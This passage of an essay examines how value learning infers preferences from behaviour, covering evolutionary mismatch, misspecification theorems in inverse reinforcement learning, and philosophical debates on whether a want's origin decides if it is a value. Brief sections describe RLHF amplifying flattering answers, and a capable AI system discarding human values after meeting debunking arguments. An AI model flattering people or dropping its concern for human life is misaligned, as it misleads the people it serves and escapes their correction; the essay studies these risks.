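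The turtles are a much better case. Biologists know what crawling towards light does for a hatchling on a dark beach, they can see how town lights interfere, and when a town turns its lights off, more hatchlings reach the sea. Hall's trial partly meets this standard, since it changed people's food and their intake changed within days. But it couldn't show what their appetites had evolved to do, and Brunstrom's reanalysis suggests the answer is more complicated than getting calories.

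Calling many other habits a "mismatch" may only express disapproval. People often use the word for watching short videos for hours but rarely for reading novels for hours, though no Stone Age ancestor did either. *Evolutionary mismatch* (Manus, 2018) defines the term as the persistence of gene variants that were once adaptive but that selection no longer favours in a new environment. Showing that video-watching fits this definition would require identifying a heritable tendency behind it, finding out how that tendency helped people's ancestors, and showing that it no longer gives people a reproductive advantage. Critics of the videos usually argue that they waste time and make people unhappy. That may well be true, but surveys and experiments can test it without any theory about the Stone Age.

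Even a genuine mismatch may not be a mistake by the person's own standards. Contraception causes one of the clearest mismatches under Cofnas's definition because it prevents sex from leading to conception, but couples who use it want that result.

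## How errors about people turn into errors about preferences

Any model of a person will be wrong somewhere. Value learners could tolerate this and improve their models over time if small errors in a model always led to small errors in the inferred reward function. But in the sweet-food example, one wrong assumption about what drives a woman's appetite reversed the sign of her inferred concern for nourishment. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to prove how much wrong assumptions can distort the inferred reward function, and their theorems seem at first to contradict each other.

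### When a model counts as robust

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives a general definition of robustness to errors about how people plan. The learner assumes that people use a planner *f*, and the planner they really use is *g*. A person with the true reward function *R*\* follows the policy *g*(*R*\*). The learner looks for a reward function *R*<sub>h</sub> that would produce the same policy under *f*, so that *f*(*R*<sub>h</sub>) = *g*(*R*\*). The learner's model is misspecified if *f* and *g* differ, and it is robust to that misspecification if *R*<sub>h</sub> is still guaranteed to be close enough to *R*\*.

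In the 2023 paper, two reward functions were either close enough or not. They might have to recommend the same best policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced this with a distance *d*. They call *f* ε-robust to misspecification with *g* if

*f*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂) implies *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂) ≤ ε

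for all the reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ that the learner considers possible. The definition also requires that *f* and *g* differ, that *f* is at least this accurate when it is correct, and that people never do anything *f* treats as impossible.

Skalse and Abate compare reward functions using a distance called STARC, because the difference between the raw numbers doesn't show whether two reward functions lead to the same decisions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any decision. Rewarding coffee 0.001 more than tea, instead of tea 0.001 more than coffee, barely changes the numbers but reverses the decision. STARC removes every difference that has no effect on how a reward function ranks policies, scales what remains to a standard size, and then compares the results. A distance of 0 means the same ranking and 1 means the opposite ranking. A reward function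 that ranks all policies equally is at distance 0.5 from every reward function that doesn't.

### Three standard models

The model of people as perfect optimizers tolerates no misspecification. Suppose a woman likes coffee best. If she optimizes perfectly, she always orders coffee, whichever of tea and cocoa she ranks higher. Her behaviour therefore can't reveal her full ranking, even when the model is correct.

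Once the model is wrong, a learner using it also can't reliably identify her best option. The model treats everything she does as one of the best things she could have done, and everything she never does as worse. If she sometimes orders tea by mistake, the learner infers that tea is exactly as good as coffee. Every departure from optimality changes which options the learner ranks as best.

The Boltzmann-rational model does much better. Skalse and Abate proved that a learner using it will still find the best policies if the person gives every action some chance and chooses the best action most often in each situation, whatever her exact probabilities. To recover her ranking of all policies, the learner can be wrong only about the value of β. This fits the earlier smoker calculation, where changing β from 1 to 0.1 turned 2.2 into 22 but still put buying ahead of not buying. *Inferring Transferable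 Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms that a wrong noise level only rescales the reward.

By-products and mismatch cast doubt on whether people choose the best action most often. The weak-willed smoker buys cigarettes on 90% of mornings, although each purchase is worth −5 to her. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to her, and a learner that relied on it would assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

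The maximum-causal-entropy model assumes that a person maximizes her reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. It makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann model for a single choice, but the two can differ over a series of choices because the bonus favours actions that lead to situations with many options, even when those actions aren't the best. Skalse and Abate found that a learner using this model can still recover the full ranking if it is wrong about the size of the bonus, but not if it makes any other error. For a learner that only needs the best policies, they place the model's robustness between that of the other two models.

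Tests of newer methods still often focus on noise. *MAVRL* (2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback, includes a test in which simulated people compare options almost at random (β = 0.01), while the learner assumes they choose much more reliably (β = 5). This is a severe test of how well a method works with limited data, but in theory a wrong noise level is the least harmful kind of error.

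### Small errors about time and consequences

All three models need a discount rate, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so a designer is likely to get the rate slightly wrong. In 2023 Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models is guaranteed to find the right policies if the discount rate is wrong, but they presumed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct answer.

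A year later they proved that it needn't. If the assumed and true rates differ at all, a standard model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so its worst-case error is no smaller than that of a learner that ignores the evidence and concludes that the person is indifferent to everything.

Skalse and Abate explain this using a journey with an optional stop. Suppose a woman can walk straight to work or go to a café first. We can take any reward function for her, add 0.9*x* for reaching the café, and subtract *x* from the walk from there to work. If she discounts the next step to 0.9 of its full weight, the changes cancel out (0.9*x* − 0.9*x* = 0) and she behaves as before. If she discounts it to 0.89, the café route comes out 0.01*x* better. With *x* = 1,000, that advantage is 10, which could outweigh everything else about the journey. Two reward functions that are equivalent at one discount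 rate can therefore lead to different choices at a slightly different rate.

The same result holds for the dynamics of the environment, meaning the chances that each action leads to each outcome. For example, a floor might be so slippery that a step to the right is equally likely to take someone straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives 2 for each diagonal and −1 for going straight. Under both, steps to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed. Since a step to the right earns 1 on average under either function, someone on this floor will behave identically under both. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, going right is better under the first function and going left is better under the second.

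Evolutionary mismatch is an error of this kind, because the learner interprets an old appetite using the dynamics of a modern kitchen.

Skalse and Abate also show that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward can guarantee a good answer if the observed policy is slightly off. A Boltzmann-rational woman with β = 1 who prefers tea by 0.001 chooses it 50.025% of the time, and one who prefers coffee by 0.001 chooses tea 49.975% of the time, so a tiny error in the record could reverse the inferred preference. That reversal would hardly matter to her, but ruling out very small rewards doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards can also nearly cancel out, as they did at the café.

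These results concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to remove the guarantee. Such a pair can be unrealistic, since few people would value reaching a café at 900 and leaving it at −1,000. Skalse and Abate suggest that excluding such reward functions in advance might avoid some of the negative results, but the designer would need to be sure that this didn't also exclude the person's true reward function.

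### A limit on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ π\*(*a*) ln(π\*(*a*) / π̃(*a*)),

where π\*(*a*) is the real probability that the person takes action *a*, and π̃(*a*) is the probability that the learner's model would give if it knew her true reward function. The divergence is 0 if the two agree everywhere. It is measured in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.

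They began with a negative result. Suppose a woman can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the learner wants to know whether she likes low settings or high ones. She likes low settings, but she hugely overrates a sliver of settings right next to 1. If the sliver is narrow enough, her behaviour as a whole barely differs from that of a Boltzmann-rational person who likes low settings. But if the learner sees only one choice, and it falls in the sliver, the learner will conclude that she likes settings as high as possible.

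Hong and colleagues generalized this into a theorem for continuous actions. According to the theorem, for any assumed model, any finite set of observations and any small number ε, there could be a person who diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones observed. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for that person would be more than half of the largest possible. "Half" is slightly too strong, because an inferred value in the middle of the range is at most half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of the maximum. Even so, a tiny divergence from the model can clearly lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

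The proof puts the quirk exactly where the observations fall. Hong and colleagues call this adversarial and think it is unlikely in practice. To rule it out, they assume that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward parameter θ, bends downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number *c*, so the curve can have only one peak.

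For example, if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make her switch to vanilla. This plausible assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up leads to a reward equal to the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the probability of going up falls and then rises as θ increases.

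When log-concavity holds, they prove that

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/*c*) × E[*D*],

where θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter and θ\* the true one. The left side is the squared error averaged over the data the learner might see, and the right side averages the divergence over the situations the person actually gets into. If the human model improves, this upper limit on the error falls in proportion.

The strength of this guarantee depends on *c*. Suppose two options differ by one unit of something, and θ is how much the person values each unit. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the curvature is *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of choosing the first option. At *P* = 0.9, *c* can be at most 0.09, so the multiplier 2/*c* is at least 22. At *P* = 0.99, the multiplier is at least 200. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people's most regular habits, which are the ones a learner would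 be most confident about.

Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for particular biases. With the true discount rate γ\*, the assumed rate γ̃, |*A*| available actions and rewards of at most *R*<sub>max</sub>, a wrong discount rate produces a divergence of no more than

2|*A*|*R*<sub>max</sub> × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*)).

For two actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 3.6 nats. A model that gives two options equal odds when someone chooses the same one 90% of the time has a divergence of only 0.37 nats. The limit is proportional to the error in the discount rate, but it still allows an error of 0.01 to produce a large divergence.

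Their experiments were more encouraging than the formulas. In small simulated grids, a walker could stop at a nearby reward worth 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal worth 3, and the learner had to infer the goal's value. The researchers made some walkers underestimate their 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction, and made others short-sighted. The inferred value became less accurate as the bias grew, but small divergences always went with small errors. The same happened in a version of the computer game Lunar Lander, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from the actions of players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play.

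Finally, ten people played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways to reach the landing pad. As Hong and colleagues made the assumed policy more like the players' actual policy, they inferred the pad's position more accurately.

This is evidence against the fear that any small modelling error ruins the inferred preferences. But each experiment had only one unknown number to infer. The researchers also improved the human model by mixing in increasing amounts of the players' actual behaviour, which brought it closer to the players in every respect. A designer who adds one known bias to a model and leaves out another can't count on the same steady improvement. People's behaviour also usually changes while someone is modelling it, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model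 people's mistakes assumed that their policy stays fixed over time.

### When irrational people are easier to read

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that an irrational person often reveals her preferences more clearly than a perfectly rational person would, provided the learner knows how she is irrational.

Suppose a cigarette is worth either 0.1 or 5 to someone. If she is perfectly rational, she buys it every time either way, so we can't tell from her purchases which value is right. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she buys it 52% of the time if it is worth 0.1 and 99% of the time if it is worth 5. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems of this sort, we can learn everything about a Boltzmann-rational person's reward function from her behaviour, but nothing about a rational person's.

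They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every kind except one based on loss aversion had some setting that made people's preferences easier to infer than if they were rational. A simulated driver showed why. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed, but when she planned only three steps ahead, she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. With four possible reward functions, the learner did about as well with the short-sighted driver as if it had given the true one a probability of 50%. With the far-sighted driver, it did no better than guessing, which would give the true one 25%.

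These benefits disappear if the learner assumes the wrong kind of irrationality. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. This mistake did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted walker took a small nearby reward because she hadn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the learner inferred that she didn't value the larger one much more.

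However, a rough description of the bias was often enough. Learners that assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength usually beat learners that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did learners that used the wrong formula for short-sightedness. The weak-willed smoker shows how this can happen. If a learner had the correct value for her pleasure from a cigarette, 3 units, but assumed she counted the future at a fifth of its value when she actually counted it at a tenth, it would estimate the harm at 4 instead of 8 and the cigarette's worth at −1 instead of −5. The learner would underestimate her loss but still correctly infer that smoking leaves her worse off.

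This example is consistent with the theorem that no error in the discount rate is tolerable, because the learner starts with the pleasure's true value, 3. That information rules out the huge rewards and penalties that nearly cancel out.

### Options that people never had

A learner can also be wrong about which options someone was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells two packs of peanuts. A man notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes he compared both packs infers that he likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

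Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors by how the learner's list of options relates to the person's, and by whether the person could have chosen the best option. They then ran simulations in which a robot learned from demonstrated routes across grids containing lava. In every class of error, the median loss from the mistake was zero, because the mistake usually didn't change the robot's route. But the average loss was 0.23 when the learner's list contained everything the person had considered plus a better option. It was 2.06, with a worst case of almost 25, when the list contained a better option but lacked some of the options the person had considered.

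The smoker could easily fall into this second class. Suppose the only alternative she considers to a cigarette is a day of craving, and she picks the cigarette. The learner omits craving from her options and assumes she chose among cigarettes, chewing gum and nicotine patches. Cigarettes are the worst of these three by her own standards, so when she picks one, the learner infers roughly the opposite of what she wants.

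Freedman and colleagues proved that some errors about options cancel out. Suppose a person would make the same choice from the list of options she considered as from the list the learner assumes she considered. If the two lists are equally likely to be swapped, the average loss is exactly zero. They suggest that designers err towards listing too many options. This would partly help the smoker. With a day of craving on the list, cigarettes would no longer be the worst option, but the patches she never thought of would still mislead the learner.

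Records can be missing information in the same way. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that doctors act on things they saw but nobody wrote down. A good decision may then look like a mistake, and standard methods may learn a misleading reward from it. The paper's method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. This can help identify what might be missing, but a modeller could also use it to excuse a bad decision.

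### How large the evolutionary errors are

The hopeful and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate ask what a learner can guarantee for every reward function a person might have. Hong and colleagues ask how large the average error can be, assuming that the data identify a single reward function and that behaviour is log-concave. Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely identify a single reward function, and that nobody has shown that people's behaviour is usually log-concave. They also object to measuring error by squared distance, which can be misleading, as the sweet-food example shows.

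In that example, the woman's true weight on nourishment is 1, and she picks the sweet food 90% of the time because her appetite responds as if it had 2.2 more units of nourishment than the alternative. To interpret her choices, the learner has to assume a difference in nourishment between the foods. The table shows the results of three such assumptions.

| Assumed nourishment advantage of the sweet food | Divergence (nats) | Inferred weight on nourishment | Squared error | Does she want nourishment? |
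|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.002 | 1.1 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 22 | 441 | Yes |
| −1 | 0.89 | −2.2 | 10.2 | No, she wants to avoid it |

The last row shows the learner that uses what is really in her kitchen. Given her true weight of 1, it would predict that she picks the sweet food only 27% of the time. She picks it 90% of the time, so the divergence is 0.89. The squared error in the learner's estimate of her weight is (−2.2 − 1)², or about 10.2.

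In the first row, a small modelling error does little damage, as Hong and colleagues would expect. But the second row's model is closer to her behaviour than the third row's, and its squared error is more than forty times as large. Their theorem allows this because its upper limit depends on *c* as well as on the divergence, and *c* is tiny when the assumed difference between the foods is tiny. Improving a human model therefore doesn't always reduce the squared error. The squared error is also a poor guide to the harm. If nourishment were all that mattered, weights of 1 and 22 would lead to the same choices, while a weight of −2.2 would reverse them all.

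The theorem's guarantee is useless for the model in the last row. If the weight must lie between −2.2 and 1, *c* is at most 0.09, and the theorem limits the squared error to about 20 at best. But no two weights in that range have a squared difference of more than about 10.2.

The learner couldn't calculate these divergences, because it would need to know her true weight. It can only check how well the model fits after inferring a weight, and with a weight of −2.2 the model predicts her choices perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward a maximum-entropy model fits to such behaviour is well defined but needn't be the person's own.

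By-products cause errors of a similar size. Suppose the woman who sneezes in sunlight doesn't care whether she sneezes. A Boltzmann model given her true preference would predict that she sneezes on half of sunny mornings. She sneezes on 90% of them, which gives a divergence of 0.37 and a squared error of about 4.8.

So by-products and mismatch can cause serious errors, because they bias the inference in the same direction every time. Random mistakes average out as a learner watches more mornings or more people. But if most people share an appetite for sweet food, watching a million of them only makes the learner more certain of the wrong weight.

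Evolutionary errors are mostly not adversarial in Hong and colleagues' sense. Nobody designed the woman's appetite to mislead a learner, and it has no strange spike where the learner looks. Her choices also change smoothly as the advantage of the sweet food changes, so a better model of her appetite would probably give a better answer. This is a reason to think the hopeful results apply to these errors more than the worst-case theorems suggest.

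Modern products may weaken that reason. A company that keeps adjusting its snacks or its feed to get people to choose them more often will tend to find the cases where people choose things they don't much value. A learner will then get much of its data from the situations in which choices are least reliable. The company only wants to sell more, so it isn't the adversary in the theorem, but its effect on the learner could be similar.

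### What an optimizer does with the error

A false reward function can be harmless as long as the dynamics and the discount rate stay the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under those conditions, all the reward functions that explain someone's behaviour equally well under the maximum-entropy model also imply the same difference in value between any two policies. If either the dynamics or the discount rate changes, they can imply different ones. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the standard models can guarantee that a learned reward will still lead to the right policies under new dynamics, even if the model of the person is correct.

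Hong and colleagues did not measure error by how well a system performs in a new environment, because in some environments a tiny disagreement about rewards causes a huge loss. In the grocery example, an assistant that copied the woman would pick the sweet food 90% of the time, so she would lose an average of 0.9 units of nourishment per choice compared with always picking the plainer food. An assistant that maximized the inferred reward would always pick the sweet food, and she would lose 1 unit. If it could also order from a shop that sold something 20 units less nourishing than the plainer food, it would order that, though she would never have chosen it herself. The loss grows because the assistant has more options, even though the inferred weight is no more wrong than before.

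*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more reassuring result. If a demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own version of it. But this holds only if a reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour. When the learner considers only nourishment, the weight that explains the woman's choices is −2.2, which is not close to 1.

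Training a language model on a learned reward can enlarge errors too. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way of tilting the original model towards answers with high scores:

π<sub>new</sub>(answer) ∝ π<sub>old</sub>(answer) × exp(*r*(answer)/λ).

Here *r* is the learned score, and a smaller λ lets the new model move further from the old one. Gans argues that this can amplify a misspecified reward. Suppose 1% of the original model's answers are flattering but no better than the others, and the reward model scores them 1 point too high because the people who compared answers were susceptible to flattery. With this same error, training raises the share of flattering answers to about 2.7% when λ = 1 and to about 60% when λ = 0.2, because the system with the smaller λ optimizes the reward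 harder.

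## Whether a trait's evolutionary origin decides if it is a value

Even if a value learner had a complete account of which human traits selection favoured and for what effects, it would still have to decide which traits to count as values. The account would keep it from mistaking a by-product for an adaptation, or from misjudging what an old appetite evolved to do by looking at its present effects.

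### Four wants

Selection either favoured a want or didn't, and the person who has the want either endorses or disowns it, which gives four combinations. She endorses a want if she is glad to have it and would keep it if she could choose.

| | Endorsed | Disowned |
|---|---|---|
| **Adaptation** | Love for one's child | Hostility to outsiders |
| **By-product** | Music, if Pinker is right | Compulsive gambling |

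The case that parental love is an adaptation is about as strong as any such case. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, points out that creatures inclined to attack their young would soon have died out, and that chimpanzees seem to feel a similar urge to help their offspring. A father who learns this still loves his daughter, and he would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to her.

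Hostility to outsiders may have a similar history. Street describes a deep human tendency to see someone's membership of another group as a reason to treat them worse. This tendency could have spread because it led people to help their relatives and those likely to return a favour. But a man who feels suspicious when a foreign family moves in next door may be ashamed of it and might take the pill.

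The pianist who plays every evening with the door closed endorses her music, and would still endorse it if Pinker were right that music is a by-product. Compulsive gambling is probably a by-product too. Our ancestors had no slot machines, so selection can't have favoured playing them. The urge may come from ways of learning that help animals when food is unpredictable, such as by leading them back to a tree that was bare yesterday. Some gamblers disown the urge so clearly that they ask casinos to ban them.

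Dearnaley defines values as evolved preferences, which seems to imply that a learner should keep only adaptations. Such a learner would get two of the four cases wrong by helping the man avoid his neighbours and letting the pianist's piano go out of tune.

Origin might still be useful as evidence of what someone values, if people endorse their adaptations more often than their by-products. But a learner that discards by-products could still make more mistakes than one that keeps them. Suppose someone has 60 wants that are adaptations, of which she endorses 48, and 40 that are by-products, of which she endorses 24. A learner that treats all 100 as values is wrong about the 28 she doesn't endorse. A learner that keeps only adaptations is wrong about 12 that it keeps and 24 that it discards, or 36 in total. Discarding by-products helps only if people disown most of them, and nobody has shown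 that they do.

### What history says a want is for

Some philosophers argue that history does decide what a mental state is about or for, and that a person's present makeup can't. Ruth Millikan has developed this view in detail. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, holds, roughly, that a thing can get a purpose, or "proper function", in two ways:

- It is a copy of earlier things that had some effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. This is how hearts have the function of pumping.
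- Something with a function of its own produced it as a means of performing that function. If a thirsty woman's brain forms a plan to fetch water, the plan gets its function from the system that made it.

Because both conditions concern the past, a thing can have a function it cannot perform. A broken can opener is still for opening cans. By contrast, clouds have no purpose, even though they fill rivers with rain.

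A value learner needs this distinction between working and failing to work. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a complete record of someone's behaviour can't separate her goals from her mistakes. Millikan reached a similar conclusion about what thoughts refer to, and proposed that history supplies what is missing. If a man mistakes his wife's sister for his wife in the garden and never finds out, his dispositions don't show the mistake, because responding to the sister in this way is one of them. *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996) argues that counting only his responses under normal conditions would still require history, because nobody can say which conditions are normal for his way of recognizing people without looking at how he acquired it.

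The best-known objection comes from a 1987 story by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles. Davidson thought that Swampman had no thoughts, since he had never met the friends he appeared to recognize. Many people find this hard to believe. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* expresses their reaction by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*: "If you tickle him, does he not laugh?" If Swampman does have beliefs and wants, their content doesn't come from history, because he has no history.

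Millikan replies by comparing Swampman to fool's gold, which competent English speakers can mistake for gold. She is offering a theory of what purposes turned out to be, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so an imaginary case that merely looks purposeful doesn't refute it. In the real world, nothing nearly as complicated as a person has ever lacked the right kind of history.

She also denies that human psychology applies to Swampman. Psychologists can learn about one person by studying another because people are copied from a common stock, and Swampman was not copied from it. Nothing in his body works well or badly except by an observer's standards. She writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking is. In *What really lives in the swamp*, Richmond (2023) answers that outlandish cases can illustrate how scientists reason even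 if they don't belong to any scientific kind.

The soup remark makes the theory hard to accept as a guide to how anyone should be treated. If an exact copy of the pianist came out of a swamp, burned her hand on a stove and called for help, hardly anyone would ask about her ancestors before helping. Millikan could reply that she defends her definition as useful for explaining things, not for deciding whom to help. That seems right, but then an assistant needs something besides proper functions to make that decision.

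Her theory also supports evolutionary definitions of value less than it seems to. It gives functions to learned behaviour, customs and deliberate plans as well as to inherited traits, and she argues that the function of a conscious intention is to bring about whatever the person intends. So the function of the pianist's intention to play is to make her play, whatever her ancestors used their hearing for. The ashamed neighbour's inherited suspicion and his intention to welcome the family have different functions, and both may be working as they should. A learner could work out from their history what each is for, but not which one the neighbour values.

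### The goals of genes and the goals of persons

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West put a person's own goals ahead of the spread of her genes. *Rational distinctions and adaptations* (Over and Evans, 2001) summarizes their distinction between evolutionary rationality, which is behaving in ways that spread one's genes, and normative rationality, which is behaving in ways that achieve one's own goals. Stanovich and West also distinguish two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast and automatic, and they suggest that it closely follows what used to spread genes. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and mainly serves the whole person.

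What is good for a person is usually good for their genes too, as when someone avoids a falling rock. When the two conflict, Stanovich and West want reason to serve the person. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich borrows Richard Dawkins's terms "replicators" for genes and "vehicles" for the bodies that carry them. He argues that people exist because they were good at getting genes copied, but that this doesn't oblige them to keep doing it. He adds that copying genes doesn't preserve the person either, since a descendant in the fifth generation shares only about one thirty-second of that person's genes. People can therefore set their own goals, and Prospect's *What drives the human* gives contraception as an example.

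Stanovich and West's evidence that the two systems conflict comes mostly from reasoning puzzles. In one, 150 people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and ranked several statements about her by probability. Of these, 121 thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. On the SAT, these 121 scored an average of 82 points lower than the other 29. One explanation is that people automatically read the puzzle as they would a remark in conversation, and assume that "bank teller" means one who isn't a feminist. That habit is useful in conversation, and people with more analytical ability are better at overriding it.

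Some evolutionary psychologists argue that we should judge a way of thinking by the ancestral problem it evolved to solve, and that much apparent irrationality then disappears. This may well be the better way to discover how the mind works, but it doesn't give a gambler a reason to keep gambling or to stop. Reasoning puzzles also can't show that clever people have better goals, because they measure how well people reason.

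The distinction deals well with three of the four wants. Parental love serves both the person and her genes, music serves the person, and hostility may have served the genes while harming the neighbour. Compulsive gambling serves neither the person nor the genes. But we had to know the person's own goals before we could classify each want. Stanovich can't simply equate those goals with whatever System 2 produces, because deliberate thought can also serve a craving, as when a gambler carefully plans how to hide his losses from his wife.

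### Can an evolutionary origin discredit a value?

Perhaps a want's history can show that it isn't a value, even though it can't make it one. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection is the pill. It gave us our values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were correct, so we aren't justified in holding them.

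Street's version is a dilemma for realists, who think that some things are valuable independently of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have on reflection. She argues that selection has enormously influenced what people value. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that they ought to kill other males' young. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the truths about value that they take to be independent of attitudes.

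If the evolutionary origin of our values has no relation to what is truly valuable, some of our values might be right by luck, but most are probably wrong. If there is a relation, it must be that our ancestors survived partly because they could perceive what was truly valuable. Street thinks this is bad science. Ancestors who judged that they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, and saying that the judgement was also true adds nothing to the explanation. Truth also can't explain why people are hostile to outsiders if the hostility is unjustified.

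In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that selection tracked moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail. *Darwinian Normative Skepticism* describes two more popular replies. One is that there was selection *for* values that match the truth. The other is only that there was selection *of* such values, just as selection for pumping also produced hearts that thump.

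Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a reply of the second sort. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, then many of our judgements are true, because selection led people to enjoy and seek certain things and to think them good. This holds even though our ancestors perceived no moral facts. If pleasure usually isn't good, then our values are badly wrong, and a realist should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about in either case. However, the argument doesn't settle which case we are in.

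Street herself concludes that realism about value is false. If what is valuable for someone depends on her attitudes, evolution can't have led her away from a truth independent of them. This is convenient for value learning, which aims to identify what a person values and doesn't need to establish whether those values are objectively correct.

Dale and Saad argue that debunking would still matter to such a system. Many people want their values to take account of the best evidence, so a system that served them would have to consider where those values came from. Dale and Saad also worry about how far a capable AI system might extend the argument. If its developers trained it to accept that prejudice against outsiders and indifference to animals are relics of tribal instincts, it might reason that the special importance people give to friends and family comes from the same instincts, and discard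 that too. They point out that even if a system learned the right values through inverse reinforcement learning, it could still abandon them when it later met a debunking argument.

Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work either, because their premises appear throughout ordinary texts about biology and knowledge. A system that noticed the gap might infer that someone had hidden the arguments because they were good. Dale and Saad would rather a system change its values too little than too much, because people can correct the first mistake later. A powerful system that wrongly dropped its concern for human life might leave nobody to correct it.

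One proposal is to give decisions to a "parliament" of AI systems with very different philosophical views, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. To test it, researchers could invent data showing that the belief that early death is bad has a purely evolutionary origin, then ask three differently trained copies of GPT-4 to vote on killing a fictional person for a slightly larger budget. One vote against would be enough to save the person. The parliament seems a sensible precaution, although three copies of the same model might share more blind spots than one would expect from their different instructions.

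Dale and Saad's worry about friends and family also shows what is wrong with using debunking to sort wants. If a history of selection discredits hostility to outsiders, it discredits love for one's child just as much. Compulsive gambling would not be discredited, because it is a by-product of selection. If by-products were discredited too, the learner would have no wants left to count as values. People who use the evolutionary story against prejudice usually also object to prejudice for other reasons, such as the harm it does.

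### Endorsement on reflection

Those other objections come from people examining their own wants. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting heroin, from second-order desires about which desires to have. To explain why Stanovich relies on this distinction, Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* gives the example of an addict who prefers heroin but would prefer not to prefer it. A learner could therefore count a want as a value if the person would still want to have that want after thinking it over with the relevant facts.

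The table used endorsement to divide the four wants, so the fact that this test gives the expected answer for all of them is no evidence for it. The better argument is that the test explains why the origin of a want sometimes seems to matter. If the neighbour learns that his suspicion is left over from ancestral feuds, he may find it easier to dismiss, because he had assumed he was noticing something about the family. Learning the origin of his love for his daughter gives the father no similar reason to dismiss it, because that love never depended on a belief about where it came from.

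Endorsement can also be mistaken. Some people are proud of their hostility to outsiders, and others disown harmless desires because they learned to be ashamed of them, as the pianist might if her church had told her that music was vanity. What people endorse now may rest on false beliefs, so most versions of the test ask what they would endorse if they knew more.

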